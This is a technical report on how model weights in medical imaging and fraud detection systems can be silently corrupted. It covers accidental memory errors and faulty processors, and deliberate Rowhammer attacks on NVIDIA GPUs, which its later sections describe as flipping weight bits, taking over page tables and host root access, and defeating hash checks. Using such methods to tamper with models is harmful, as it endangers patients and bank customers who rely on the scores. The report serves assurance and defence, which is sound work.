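# Reliability of medical imaging and fraud detection AI when model weights can be silently altered

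## Model weights and how a stored number can change without notice

A trained machine-learning model consists of a fixed procedure and a large collection of stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the model's outputs match known answers well enough. The weights then stay the same, and every output depends on them. Computers store weights as patterns of binary digits (bits) in memory chips, where a bit sometimes flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A program that reads the changed pattern continues with a different number, because nothing in the arithmetic marks the number as wrong.

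A mammography classifier receives a breast X-ray and returns a score between 0 and 1, and the hospital sends images that score above some threshold to a radiologist. A payment model receives the details of a card transaction (the amount, the merchant, the card's recent history) and also returns a score, and the bank holds or refuses payments that score high. Nobody knows the right answer when either model returns its score, so a wrong score looks much like a right one. A missed cancer may come to light a year or more later, and a missed fraud when the cardholder reads a statement.

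The basic operation in a neural network is a weighted sum. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the total on. An input of 2 with a weight of 0.01 adds 0.02 to the total. If the weight changes to 655, the same input adds 1,310, and the unit's other inputs hardly affect the total.

### Where the weights sit

A classifier with 25 million weights of 16 bits each takes up 50 megabytes, or 400 million bits. Copies of these bits exist in several places at once. At start-up, software copies the weights from a file on disk into the computer's main memory (host memory), and from there into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), which does the arithmetic in many such systems. *How TensorRT Works*, the manual for a library that compiles trained models for NVIDIA's GPUs, says that when the library loads the compiled file, it sets aside GPU memory for the weights,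 roughly as much as the size of the file. The GPU then fetches weights from its memory chips through two levels of cache, which are small, fast memories on the processor itself. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes this layout for NVIDIA cards.

Compilation makes further copies of the weights. According to the same TensorRT manual, host memory typically holds at least two sets of them during this step, and the library may combine the weights of adjoining operations into new numbers. A bit that flips during compilation can end up in the compiled file. If an operator then records a hash of that file (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes), later checks against the hash will pass even though the model is damaged.

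Operators who verify a model generally do so around loading, by comparing the file's hash with a recorded one. According to *Model Management*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its Triton model server, the server by default loads its models at start-up and ignores later changes to the files. Once a model has fully loaded, an administrator can alter or even delete its weight files, and the server will keep working from memory until someone restarts it, which may not happen for weeks. An auditor who hashes the file during that time can confirm that the file is intact, but this doesn't verify the copy in GPU memory that produces the scores.

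### One flipped bit in one weight

How much a flipped bit matters depends on the number format. FP16, a common format for running models, spends 1 bit on the sign, 5 on the exponent and 10 on the mantissa, the digits of the number. It is scientific notation in base two. An ordinary FP16 value equals

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × 1.m

where s is the sign bit, e is the exponent field read as a whole number, and m stands for the mantissa bits after the binary point. The number 0.01 is 1.28 × 2^−7, so e is 8, which in five binary digits is 01000. Flip the first digit and the field reads 11000, or 24. The exponent has gone from −7 to 9, the value has grown by a factor of 2^16 (65,536), and the weight is now about 655.

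Other flips in the same weight do far less:

| Bit that flips | 0.01 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.01 |
| Exponent, top bit | about 655 |
| Exponent, second bit | about 0.000017 |
| Exponent, third bit | about 0.16 |
| Exponent, fourth bit | about 0.04 |
| Exponent, lowest bit | about 0.02 |
| Mantissa, top bit | about 0.014 |
| Mantissa, lowest bit | about 0.00999 |

The flip in the last row changes the weight by less than 0.1%, which is no worse than ordinary rounding. For this weight, flipping one of the sixteen bits is disastrous, and the effects of flipping the others range from noticeable to negligible. The weight 0.01 is typical in having a 0 in its top exponent bit, because every FP16 number smaller than 2 in magnitude has one there, and trained weights mostly lie well below 2. For weights between 1 and 2, flipping that bit fills the exponent field with ones, which the format reserves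 for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an undefined result.

Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, work out how bit flips change a weight stored in BF16, another 16-bit format, with 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. If we count exponent bits from zero at the low end, flipping bit p from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2 to the power 2^p, and the error has no useful upper limit. Flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the weight by the same factor, so the error cannot exceed the weight's own size. Flipping one mantissa bit changes the value by at most half, and even if all the mantissa bits flip together, the error stays smaller than the original value.

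BF16 has the same 8-bit exponent as FP32, the 32-bit format that was long the default. In both formats the top exponent bit carries a factor of 2^128, compared with 2^16 in FP16. Flipping that bit would turn the weight of 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10^36, instead of about 655 as in FP16. The larger error may be preferable, because it soon overflows into infinity or NaN, which a simple output check can detect. A weight of 655 gives finite results throughout much of a network, and a final score between 0 and 1 may look ordinary.

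Many deployed models store weights as 8-bit integers (INT8) to save memory. An INT8 weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, which the software multiplies by a scale factor shared by a group of weights. With a scale of 0.01, the integer 1 represents a weight of 0.01. Flipping its top bit gives −127, so the weight becomes −1.27. This change of 128 steps is the most that one flip can cause, but it is still harmful because it gives the weight the wrong sign and nearly the largest size that the format allows. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) compares integer and floating-point weights in a fault-injection experiment, which used electromagnetic pulses to change bits deliberately in a test system. The pulses widened the range of the FP32 weights by an average factor of about 10^39 and that of the FP16 weights by about 10^6, while the scale factor kept the integer weights within bounds.

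This protection assumes that the scale factor is sound. The scale is usually a floating-point number, and flipping a bit in its exponent multiplies every weight that uses it. For this reason, *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), an analysis of bit flips in several formats, ranks quantised models with a stored scale below plain integers. An assurer who reads "INT8 model" in a specification should still ask how the system stores and protects its scales.

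### What error-correcting memory catches

Error-correcting codes (ECC) are a standard hardware defence against flipped bits. The memory controller stores extra check bits with the data and uses them to find errors on each read. Common server memory has 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data (Kim, Kim and colleagues, *Cerberus*, 2026). Each check bit records whether a certain group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the controller reads the data, it recalculates these parities and compares them with the stored check bits. The pattern of mismatches, called the syndrome, depends only on which bits have changed, not on the data's values.

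The usual code is SECDED, short for single-error correction, double-error detection. Each single-bit error produces a unique syndrome, so if one of the 72 bits is wrong, the controller can look up its position, flip it back and send the model correct data. If two bits are wrong, the syndrome matches no single-bit error. The controller then reports an uncorrectable error, because it cannot determine which bits to repair.

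Neither guarantee covers three wrong bits. Their syndrome has odd parity, like that of a single error, and often matches the syndrome of a fourth bit that was correct. The controller then flips that bit, records a successful repair and delivers data with four errors. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened to about 55% of triple errors. Counting syndromes gives nearly the same figure, since 8 check bits allow 128 syndromes of odd parity and 72 of them belong to single bits. In the remaining cases the syndrome matches no single bit and the controller reports an error. Larger groups of flips can also turn one valid block into another, in which case the syndrome is zero and the controller detects no error. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) attributes both failures to the decoder's design, which cannot count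 the actual errors and relies on uncorrectable ones being rare.

Many newer memory chips contain a second, internal code that repairs single errors before the data leave the chip. Two codes are mostly safer than one, but they can interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues report earlier results in which the internal code turned about 45% of double errors into triple errors, and the outer SECDED code then wrongly repaired about 55% of those. As a result, roughly a quarter of double errors went undetected, although SECDED alone would have detected every one. The DDR5 memory standard now confines such wrong repairs to a small region of the chip so that the outer code is more likely to handle them.

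Bit flips are not always independent. Neighbouring memory cells share circuits, so a single fault can corrupt three or more bits of one block. Ko and colleagues note that current GPU memories have 2 bytes of check bits for each 32-byte block, while realistic faults can corrupt up to 4 bytes. Neutron-beam tests described in *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* suggest that other codes with the same number of check bits as SECDED can cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude.

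ECC leaves two further gaps, however strong the code is. First, it protects a number only from the moment the controller encodes it, so if a processor miscalculates a weight and then stores it, the check bits will match the wrong value. Second, ECC may be off, in which case even a single flipped bit reaches the model uncorrected. NVIDIA lists single-bit correction among the memory features of its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPU generations, but ECC is optional on workstation cards such as the A6000. Lin and colleagues, who flipped bits on that card using Rowhammer (rapid, repeated activation of neighbouring memory rows), found that systems leave ECC off by default.

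### Crashes, reported errors and silent corruption

The same physical fault can therefore have quite different consequences for the hospital or the bank. Meta (2025) sorts the hardware faults in its data centres into static, transient and silent errors. Static errors include a device that will not power on. Transient errors come and go with load or temperature and include random crashes. In silent errors, the hardware computes a wrong result and leaves no trace. For someone who must assure a model, the useful distinction is between faults that stop the service or produce a message and faults that do neither.

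A crash is disruptive but easy to notice, because the radiologists' worklist has no scores or the bank falls back on simpler rules. A reported error is nearly as safe. According to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*, when an NVIDIA GPU successfully contains an error, the driver terminates the affected application and takes the faulty page of memory out of use, while other applications keep running. When the model server restarts, it loads fresh weights into memory that the driver has not withdrawn, so some scores are late but none comes from the faulty memory.

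Silent data corruption is a wrong stored or computed value that the hardware does not report. The server responds on time and its logs look normal, but the model's scores are wrong for some or all inputs. The software around the model can also turn an obvious fault into a silent one. Suppose a corrupted payment model returns NaN ("not a number") as its score, and the bank's rule is to hold any payment with a score above 0.9. In standard floating-point arithmetic, the comparison "NaN is greater than 0.9" is false, so the payment goes through, and the system alerts no one unless a programmer has added a check for NaN.

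### Lasting changes, one-off errors and drift

Silent errors differ in how long they last. *RobustNCL* (2026), a study of memory faults in networks that keep learning, assumes that a faulty bit stays in memory until new data overwrite it. A model that only scores inputs never writes to its weights, so a flipped bit in GPU memory can stay until the server reloads the model. Meanwhile, it can affect the score of every mammogram or payment that uses the weight. A flip in a cached copy usually doesn't last as long, because the processor soon discards the copy and fetches the weight again.

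If a disturbance upsets one multiplication rather than a stored weight, one score may come out wrong, but the next run of the same image gives the right result. *NAPER* (2025), a scheme for protecting neural networks, covers flips in weights held in caches and main memory and leaves faults in logic circuits and temporary results to other methods. This division is practical because inspecting the weights cannot reveal an earlier multiplication error. A manufacturing defect in a chip falls between the two cases because it leaves the weights intact but may cause the same miscalculation whenever certain data and temperatures recur.

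*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reports both passing and lasting faults on real hardware. The experimenters fired electromagnetic pulses at a small plug-in accelerator while it classified a set of 512 images. In some trials, only the disturbed inference was wrong, and the next run on the same image matched the original answer. In others, accuracy fell to almost nothing until the experimenters reloaded the model. In milder cases, the label changed for one or two of the 512 images and stayed changed in later runs, which the experimenters attribute to damage in a single weight or instruction. These cases should worry a hospital most, because overall accuracy would hardly move. The experimenters distinguished lasting faults from passing ones by comparing the disturbed output with the next output for the same image, and an operator can do the same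 with stored inputs.

Drift, a gradual change in inputs or performance after deployment, can produce similar symptoms with no fault in the machine. It usually happens because the world has changed. A clinic buys a new X-ray unit whose images have a different contrast, or fraudsters move from large purchases to many small ones, and the scores become less reliable even though the weights have not changed. Retraining may help with drift. If the cause is a flipped bit, the remedy is to reload a verified copy of the weights, and retraining would waste weeks because the original model was sound. Drift mostly builds up over weeks, while a flipped bit changes scores abruptly, but timing is not conclusive because a new X-ray unit can also cause a sudden change. Comparing the weights in memory with a trusted record gives better evidence. A mismatch that no authorised update explains means the weights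 are corrupted. If they match and the record itself is sound, the weights are intact, which leaves the inputs and the arithmetic to examine.

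## Accidental corruption: memory errors and faulty chips

Weights and calculations can be corrupted without an attacker. A particle can strike a memory cell and flip its bit, a weak or worn cell can lose its contents, and a processor with a manufacturing defect can miscalculate without reporting an error. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory handles most memory errors, but it can't correct a processor's miscalculations. An operator who wants to know how often to expect errors therefore needs separate estimates for the memory and the processor.

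### Particle strikes and NVIDIA's beam tests

Cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere and produce showers of neutrons, some of which reach the ground. When a neutron hits an atom in a chip, the collision can release enough charge to flip one bit or several neighbouring ones. The chip is unharmed, and the affected memory cells work normally once the computer writes new data to them. Engineers call this a soft error.

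A single chip suffers soft errors so rarely that nobody can measure the rate by waiting, so manufacturers put chips in a neutron beam. Gupta, Lo and Callegari (2024), in *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes Under Neutron Beam*, describe how NVIDIA does this at ChipIr, a British beamline. The beam is about a billion times as intense as the natural background, so an hour in it corresponds to some 114,000 years of ordinary use. The engineers fill a test chip's memory with a known pattern, leave it in the beam for five minutes, read the memory back and record every bit that differs. They repeat this for 600 to 700 minutes at several supply voltages. The result is a rate in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours:

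FIT per megabit = (events ÷ neutrons per cm²) × 13 × 10^9 ÷ megabits tested

The 13 in the formula is the natural neutron flux in New York City, per square centimetre per hour. If 10^10 neutrons per cm² caused 10 events in a 100-megabit memory, the rate would be 0.13 FIT per megabit. The formula uses events rather than flipped bits because one neutron can flip several bits. It also assumes that errors rise in proportion to neutrons, which may not hold exactly. When the engineers weakened the beam tenfold, they measured much higher rates than they expected, which they list as an open issue.

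Those tests covered logic and SRAM, the type of memory in caches. Weights mostly sit in DRAM, which stores each bit as a tiny charge on a capacitor. According to the ISIS Neutron and Muon Source, which runs ChipIr, DRAM takes up more area than any other part of a GPU and is the most sensitive to neutrons. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* reports NVIDIA's beam tests of HBM2, a kind of DRAM stacked in layers beside the processor. The experimenters traced unexpected intermittent errors to cells that the intense beam had damaged. They filtered out these errors because the natural neutron background would not cause such damage.

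The remaining errors often affected several bits close together, which the experimenters attribute to the structure of the memory. About 74% changed a single bit, about 23% changed several bits of the same byte, and roughly 3% changed more than three bits across a wider area. SECDED can therefore repair only about three quarters of these errors, and it may miss some of the rest. These proportions come from beam tests, but an operator also needs to know how often errors occur in real machines.

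### Weak and ageing cells

Kim and colleagues write that as manufacturers shrink memory cells, permanent and intermittent faults increasingly overshadow the soft errors caused by particles. A DRAM cell leaks charge, so the memory must refresh it many times a second. A weak cell can lose its charge before the next refresh. Some cells hold their charge longer at some times than at others, so they can pass the factory's tests and fail later in a hospital. Transistors in the surrounding circuits also slow down with age, so signals begin to arrive late.

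A fault in a column of cells typically flips one bit per read, while a fault in a row can flip several. In DDR5 memory, neighbouring blocks of cells share a small driver circuit, and a defect in that circuit can corrupt up to 16 bits in one read. HBM has less protection against these multi-bit errors than ordinary server memory because it has half the proportion of check bits.

A weak cell also needs a different repair from a soft error. Reloading the model fully corrects a soft error, but if the cell is weak, the new copy may be stored there again and the same weight may be corrupted again.

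### What cluster logs record

When ECC corrects a flipped bit, a counter on the GPU goes up by one. Operators who log this counter can estimate how many flips would have reached the software without ECC. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, collected such logs from three American supercomputers with 10,693 NVIDIA GPUs of the Ampere generation. Two of the three, Delta and Perlmutter, recorded single-bit errors:

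| | Delta | Perlmutter |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 849 | 7,604 |
| GPU-hours | 7.32 million | 45.79 million |
| Counter readings | every minute | every hour |
| Single-bit errors | 173,936 | 7,010,888 |
| Single-bit error events | 3,324 | 2,016 |
| Events per GPU per year | 4.0 | 0.39 |
| GPUs with any single-bit error | 5.1% | 4.5% |

An event here is a reading that shows any increase in the counter. Errors far outnumber events because they come in bursts. On one August day in 2023, Delta recorded 112,656 single-bit errors, about 65% of its total for more than a year. The rate was around 300 a minute for eight hours. The most likely explanation is that programs were repeatedly reading one or a few bad cells, which for a stored model would mean a few wrong weights rather than thousands. Events are therefore the better basis for an estimate, though their number depends on how often the operators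 read the counter. An eight-hour burst can produce 480 events on Delta but only 8 on Perlmutter. When Zhu and colleagues group the events of both machines by the hour, the average gap between events is about 25 hours on Delta and 7 on Perlmutter, or roughly 0.4 and 0.16 events per GPU per year. Much of the tenfold difference in the table is therefore due to logging.

Most GPUs had no errors during the study. Those that did usually had them for one to three weeks, and the set of affected GPUs changed over time, so replacing the GPUs with the most errors one year would not have prevented errors the next. Zhu and colleagues found no strong correlation between errors and temperature, power or utilisation. On Perlmutter, single-bit errors tended to occur on the same GPUs as double-bit errors, often on the same day, so a run of corrected single-bit errors is a useful warning of double-bit ones.

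Double-bit errors were much rarer. The three machines recorded 123 events in 67.77 million GPU-hours, or about one per GPU every 63 years. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (2024), a study of the older Summit supercomputer, found that such errors always ended the job.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers memory errors that ECC could not correct, using data from 11.7 million GPU-hours on Delta's A100 cards and newer H100 cards at the same site. An A100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once in 32 years and an H100 about once in 10, mostly because the H100 has more memory (96 GB, compared with 40 GB). Per gigabyte, the average time between errors was 11.3 million hours on the A100 and 8.5 million on the H100. The hardware reports these errors, so they aren't silent. The H100 failed to contain the damage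 in 8% of cases, but this is only about two incidents, since the data include just 24 uncorrectable errors.

### Processors that miscalculate

A processor can also get the arithmetic wrong when all the stored data are correct. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a defective processor in a Facebook (now Meta) data centre that gave wrong results without reporting an error. It returned 0 for a simple calculation, and rows went missing from a database as a result (VentureBeat, *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*). Dixit and colleagues traced the missing rows to the faulty instructions, and the company tested hundreds of thousands of machines for silent errors. Such a search can take months, according to Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021).

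Google's engineers reported similar defects in the same year and called the affected processors "mercurial cores". They traced corrupted encryption keys and broken database indexes to these cores. *Silent data corruption meets stochastic software* (2026), an essay on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes a core that may be right 99.99% of the time and fail only when a particular instruction meets particular numbers at a particular temperature. A factory test will miss the defect if it runs the instruction with other numbers or on a cooler chip.

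Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips from soft errors. Both figures are per device, not per hour, so they can't be compared directly with the yearly rates from cluster logs. The first figure suggests that about one device in a thousand is prone to miscalculate. Meta attributes the increase to the density of silicon in accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic for AI models.

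### Evidence from training runs

The largest AI training runs provide a check on this figure, because thousands of GPUs work on one calculation and a single bad one can spoil it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its language models, counts 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, 419 of them unexpected, and attributes about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) adds that the run used 16,384 H100 GPUs, and that failures of the GPUs themselves caused 30.1% of the unexpected interruptions and failures of their HBM3 memory caused 17.2%. Meta's report attributes six of the unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption. The run totaled about 2,400 GPU-years, so engineers noticed silent corruption about once per 400 GPU-years. This is a minimum, because a small error that left the training curve smooth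 would not have stopped the run.

A later run on about 32,000 GPUs had a larger share of such cases. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) lists 155 interruptions from GPU memory (22.9%) and 37 from numerical problems or silent corruption (5.5%). Investigators traced all 37 to seven host machines, and finding each cause took several hours to several days. If each host had one bad GPU, about one GPU in 4,600 was faulty. That is well below Meta's one in a thousand, but the operators had already been removing misbehaving GPUs aggressively, and they noticed the remaining ones only when evaluations of the model went wrong.

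*The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance's ByteRobust system detected 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit, or hidden, ones over three months on 9,600 GPUs. It flagged an implicit failure when the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) or the size of the weight updates jumped fivefold. Some of these failures may not have come from wrong arithmetic, so the count can't serve as a rate of silent corruption. A hospital or bank that only runs a finished model has no training loss or weight updates to monitor.

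Errors during training also matter to a buyer, because they can end up in the model that the vendor ships. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) examines permanent GPU defects that show up only intermittently, and cites evidence from production runs that they alter a model's parameters without causing any failure. *TrainSDC* (2026) finds that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. The size of the initial disturbance does not reliably predict which will happen. As with damage during compilation, a hash that the vendor records afterwards will match the damaged weights, so only tests of the model's performance can reveal the damage.

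### How many flips to expect in a year

The cluster logs allow a rough estimate of how often bits flip in stored weights. If flips are equally likely anywhere in a GPU's memory, the expected number per year in a model is the number of events per GPU per year multiplied by the model's share of the memory. A 51 MB imaging model takes up about 0.13% of a 40 GB GPU. At Delta's rate of 4.0 events per year, this gives 0.0051 flips per year, or one in about 200 years. A 140 GB language model fills three and a half such GPUs, which gives 14 flips per year.

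| Expected events per year | Before ECC, Delta's rate | Before ECC, Perlmutter's rate | After ECC, reported as uncorrectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 MB model on one GPU | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00004 to 0.00005 |
| The same model on 1,000 GPUs | 5 | 0.5 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| One 140 GB model | 14 | 1.4 | 0.11 to 0.14 |

The two middle columns are based on the single-bit events that Zhu and colleagues counted, all of which ECC corrected. They show the expected number of silent flips if ECC is off. If it is on, it corrects these flips before they affect the model. The last column uses the rates per gigabyte that Cui and colleagues measured for the A100 and the H100. ECC cannot correct those errors, but the hardware reports them.

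Errors that ECC misses don't appear in the logs, which record only what ECC detects. A pessimistic guess is that ECC misses one error for every one it reports, which is about the chance that SECDED wrongly repairs a triple error. On this assumption, 1,000 imaging installations with ECC on would together have one silent memory error every 20 to 25 years. With ECC off, they would have between one every two years and five a year. If these errors fell evenly across the bits of 16-bit weights, one in sixteen would hit the top exponent bit, where a flip does the most harm. At the higher rate, which is Delta's, that would happen about once every three years across the 1,000 sites.

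Several of the assumptions could shift the result by a factor of ten. Counting raw errors instead of events would multiply Delta's figure by about 50 and Perlmutter's by about 3,500, but would mostly count the same bad cells repeatedly. Grouping events by the hour would reduce Delta's figure to a tenth. The errors are also less evenly spread than the averages suggest. Only about one GPU in twenty had any, so most of the 1,000 sites would never have a flip, while an affected site might have the same weight fail after every restart.

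Meta's figure implies that about one of the 1,000 GPUs would be prone to miscalculate. The defect might never affect a score, since it may lie in an instruction that the model doesn't use. Once ECC is on, though, a defective processor still looks like a greater risk than a silent flip in memory. Better memory doesn't prevent processor errors, so the operator has to test the outputs.

### From large fleets to a hospital workstation

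Meta, Google and ByteDance run hyperscale fleets of many thousands of similar machines, which they monitor constantly. Delta, Perlmutter and Summit are smaller research clusters, but professional staff also monitor their errors and replace bad cards. The logs come almost entirely from data-centre GPUs, most of which use HBM. Delta also had 400 A40 cards with GDDR6 memory, which is common in workstations, but Zhu and colleagues couldn't separate the A40s' errors from those of the A100s.

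A hospital workstation may differ in important ways, above all in its ECC setting. Where ECC is off, as Lin and colleagues found it was by default on the A6000, every flip in the middle columns of the table reaches the model. The type of memory can also greatly change the error rate. *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (2024) reports 25 million errors in 135 million megabyte-hours on the Mont-Blanc prototype, a computer with mobile memory chips. This is about 300,000 times Delta's raw error rate per megabyte-hour. A few bad cells could account for much of such a total, but the difference is a reason to check before applying Delta's rate to another kind of memory.

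The effects of age and cooling are harder to judge. A workstation may stay in service longer than a data-centre GPU, giving its cells and circuits more time to wear. Zhu and colleagues found little connection between temperature and errors, but all their machines had liquid cooling, and the GPUs averaged between 29 and 38 °C. An air-cooled card in a cabinet with a dusty filter can run much hotter than the range their data cover.

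The closest evidence for ordinary computers dates from 2009. *Hard Data on Soft Errors* reports a memory test run on more than 20,000 NVIDIA GPUs that their owners had volunteered for Folding@home, a distributed protein research project. Over 200 terabyte-hours of testing, the GPUs showed a measurable rate of memory faults, which depended on the pattern of data in memory. Those cards are many generations out of date, so the study is better evidence that such faults occur outside data centres than of how often they occur now.

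An operator can replace much of this guesswork with local data. If ECC is on, NVIDIA's management tools show the same counters that Zhu and colleagues logged, and a year of readings from a hospital group's own GPUs will give a more relevant error rate than one from any supercomputer. If ECC is off, the tools have no counts of corrected errors to show, and the operator would have to take the machine out of service to run a memory test.

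## Deliberate corruption through Rowhammer, and the protections in hardware

An attacker who can run a program on a GPU can sometimes flip bits in another program's memory without reading or writing that memory. The technique, Rowhammer, exploits a physical weakness of DRAM and works even when the victim's software has no bugs. Researchers have studied it in ordinary computer memory since 2014, and in 2025 a group at the University of Toronto demonstrated it on a separate graphics card for the first time. The estimates for accidental errors don't apply to such an attack because they assume that flips are rare and random. An attacker can cause thousands of flips in an hour and keep trying until one does damage.

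### How reading one row disturbs its neighbours

A DRAM chip arranges its memory cells in rows. The chip has to activate a whole row to read any part of it, and each activation makes a little charge leak from cells in nearby rows. A regular refresh normally restores the charge before any bit flips. But if a program activates the same row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The program has only read its own data, so the usual software barriers between programs don't stop it.

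The Rowhammer threshold is the number of activations it takes to flip a bit. Lin and colleagues cite thresholds of about 139,000 for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for the later DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type. Ordinary computer memory has become easier to disturb over the years, so a newer machine isn't necessarily safer. On the A6000 workstation card, Lin and colleagues measured a minimum threshold of about 12,300.

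Manufacturers have added a small circuit to the chips as a defence. It detects rows that programs activate unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, and the Toronto group bypassed it on the A6000.

### GPUHammer: eight flips on one card

The 2025 attack, GPUHammer, targeted an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory and ECC switched off. It flipped eight bits across four of the card's memory banks, about 1% of its memory, with at least one flip in each bank. Six bits flipped from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0.

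The attacker in this experiment is a user without administrator rights who can run code on the same GPU as the victim. The two take turns on the processor in slices of about a quarter of a second, while both keep their data in the card's memory. The attack also depended on RAPIDS, a widely used memory manager that immediately reuses memory freed by another program. Lin and colleagues left attacks on NVIDIA's standard memory allocator to future work.

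The victim was a program that classified images using one of five well-known neural networks with FP16 weights. All five had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

| Network | No flip | Top exponent bit flipped | Lowest mantissa bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 56.66 |
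| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 72.22 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 | 80.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 77.20 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 69.88 |

A single flip in the top exponent bit reduced all five networks to about chance, which is 0.1% accuracy with 1,000 categories. Another flip in the same position did as much damage, and a flip higher up in the mantissa was as harmless as the one in the last column.

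The table shows the lowest accuracy reached in 50 attempts, which took about half an hour per model. In each attempt, the experimenters moved the model in memory so that the flip hit a different weight. With one of the two exponent flips, the largest loss in the first two attempts averaged about 20% of the original accuracy across the five networks. After eight attempts, it averaged more than 99%. A single attempt therefore reduced accuracy by at most about a fifth on average. That smaller loss is a better guide to the effect of an accidental flip in the top exponent bit than the table, which better represents what an attacker who can try repeatedly could do.

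None of the flips hit the top exponent bit of an FP32 weight, so the attack did little damage to models in that format. Lin and colleagues expected a longer search to find such a flip. They later found tens of thousands of flips on the same model of card, so choosing FP32 offers little protection.

### How hospitals and banks came into the story

In *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, its 2025 announcement of the work by Lin and colleagues, the University of Toronto describes the fall in accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The university says such a loss could have serious consequences for applications such as hospital image analysis and bank fraud detection. It gives these only as examples, and Lin and colleagues did not attack a medical imaging model or a fraud model.

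Whether a Rowhammer attack works depends on the graphics card, its settings and who can run code on it, so the published experiments don't support claims about broad classes of system. Later accounts are less careful about this. Aviatrix, a cloud-security company, lists medical imaging systems with NVIDIA GPUs as vulnerable and associates the attacks with violations of HIPAA, the American health privacy law. It also writes that trading and analytics platforms face complete compromise.

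The university's suggestion is still reasonable for imaging. Many imaging classifiers use the same network designs as the five in the table, and a flip in the top exponent bit enlarges a weight just as much whatever the network has learned to recognise. But the fall to 0.1% doesn't carry over directly to a classifier that returns one score for one disease, where even random guessing would often be right. The suggestion is weaker for fraud detection, because many banks score payments with decision trees, which don't have weights of this kind.

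According to the same announcement, the people most at risk are those who manage cloud systems where several users share a GPU, not home or office users. A bank that scores payments on rented, shared GPUs is closer to the conditions of the experiment than an image-reading workstation that runs only its vendor's software, which is more like an office computer.

### The attacks of April 2026

GPUHammer could damage a model only if a weak memory cell happened to hold an important bit of a weight. Three attacks published in April 2026 (GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge) removed this limitation by corrupting the GPU's page tables. These tables translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations, and so control which memory the program can reach. Flipping a bit in the right entry can give an attacker's program access to the page tables, and through them to the rest of the GPU's memory.

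An attacker with that access can set any weight to any value. They could make changes far subtler than making one weight enormous, and these might barely affect the model's overall accuracy. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* reports that the GPUBreach experimenters reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to zero and could also extract the weights of language models under certain conditions.

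All three attacks can also spread from the GPU to the host computer. The main barrier between the two is the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), which limits the parts of host memory that a device such as a GPU can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge take over the host only if the IOMMU is off. GPUBreach also exploits memory-safety flaws in NVIDIA's driver, so it works even when the IOMMU is on. In each case the attacker can gain root access (full administrative control) and then replace the model file, the recorded hash and the program that compares them, so a check that runs on the same machine is no longer trustworthy.

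The attacks needed few bit flips. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that GeForge produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on a workstation card. The flips were mostly isolated, and ECC was enough to stop all three attacks. NVIDIA had recommended enabling ECC in a July 2025 security notice.

### GPUThor and error-correcting memory

That advice became insufficient in August 2026. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, describe a much more intense attack, which they tested on four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation. They attacked four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off:

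| Card | Bits flipped | Flips per GB | Double flips in one ECC block | Triple flips in one ECC block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

An ECC block here is 16 bytes of data, which the experimenters believe is the amount these cards protect with one set of check bits. If ECC had been on, it should have corrected the blocks with one flipped bit and reported errors in the 387 blocks with two. It could have wrongly reported the two blocks with three flipped bits as corrected.

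The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) mistakenly presents the 387 double and two triple errors as results with ECC on. The experimenters could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not allow it. On the A6000, four banks produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple error that it silently miscorrected and counted as a repair.

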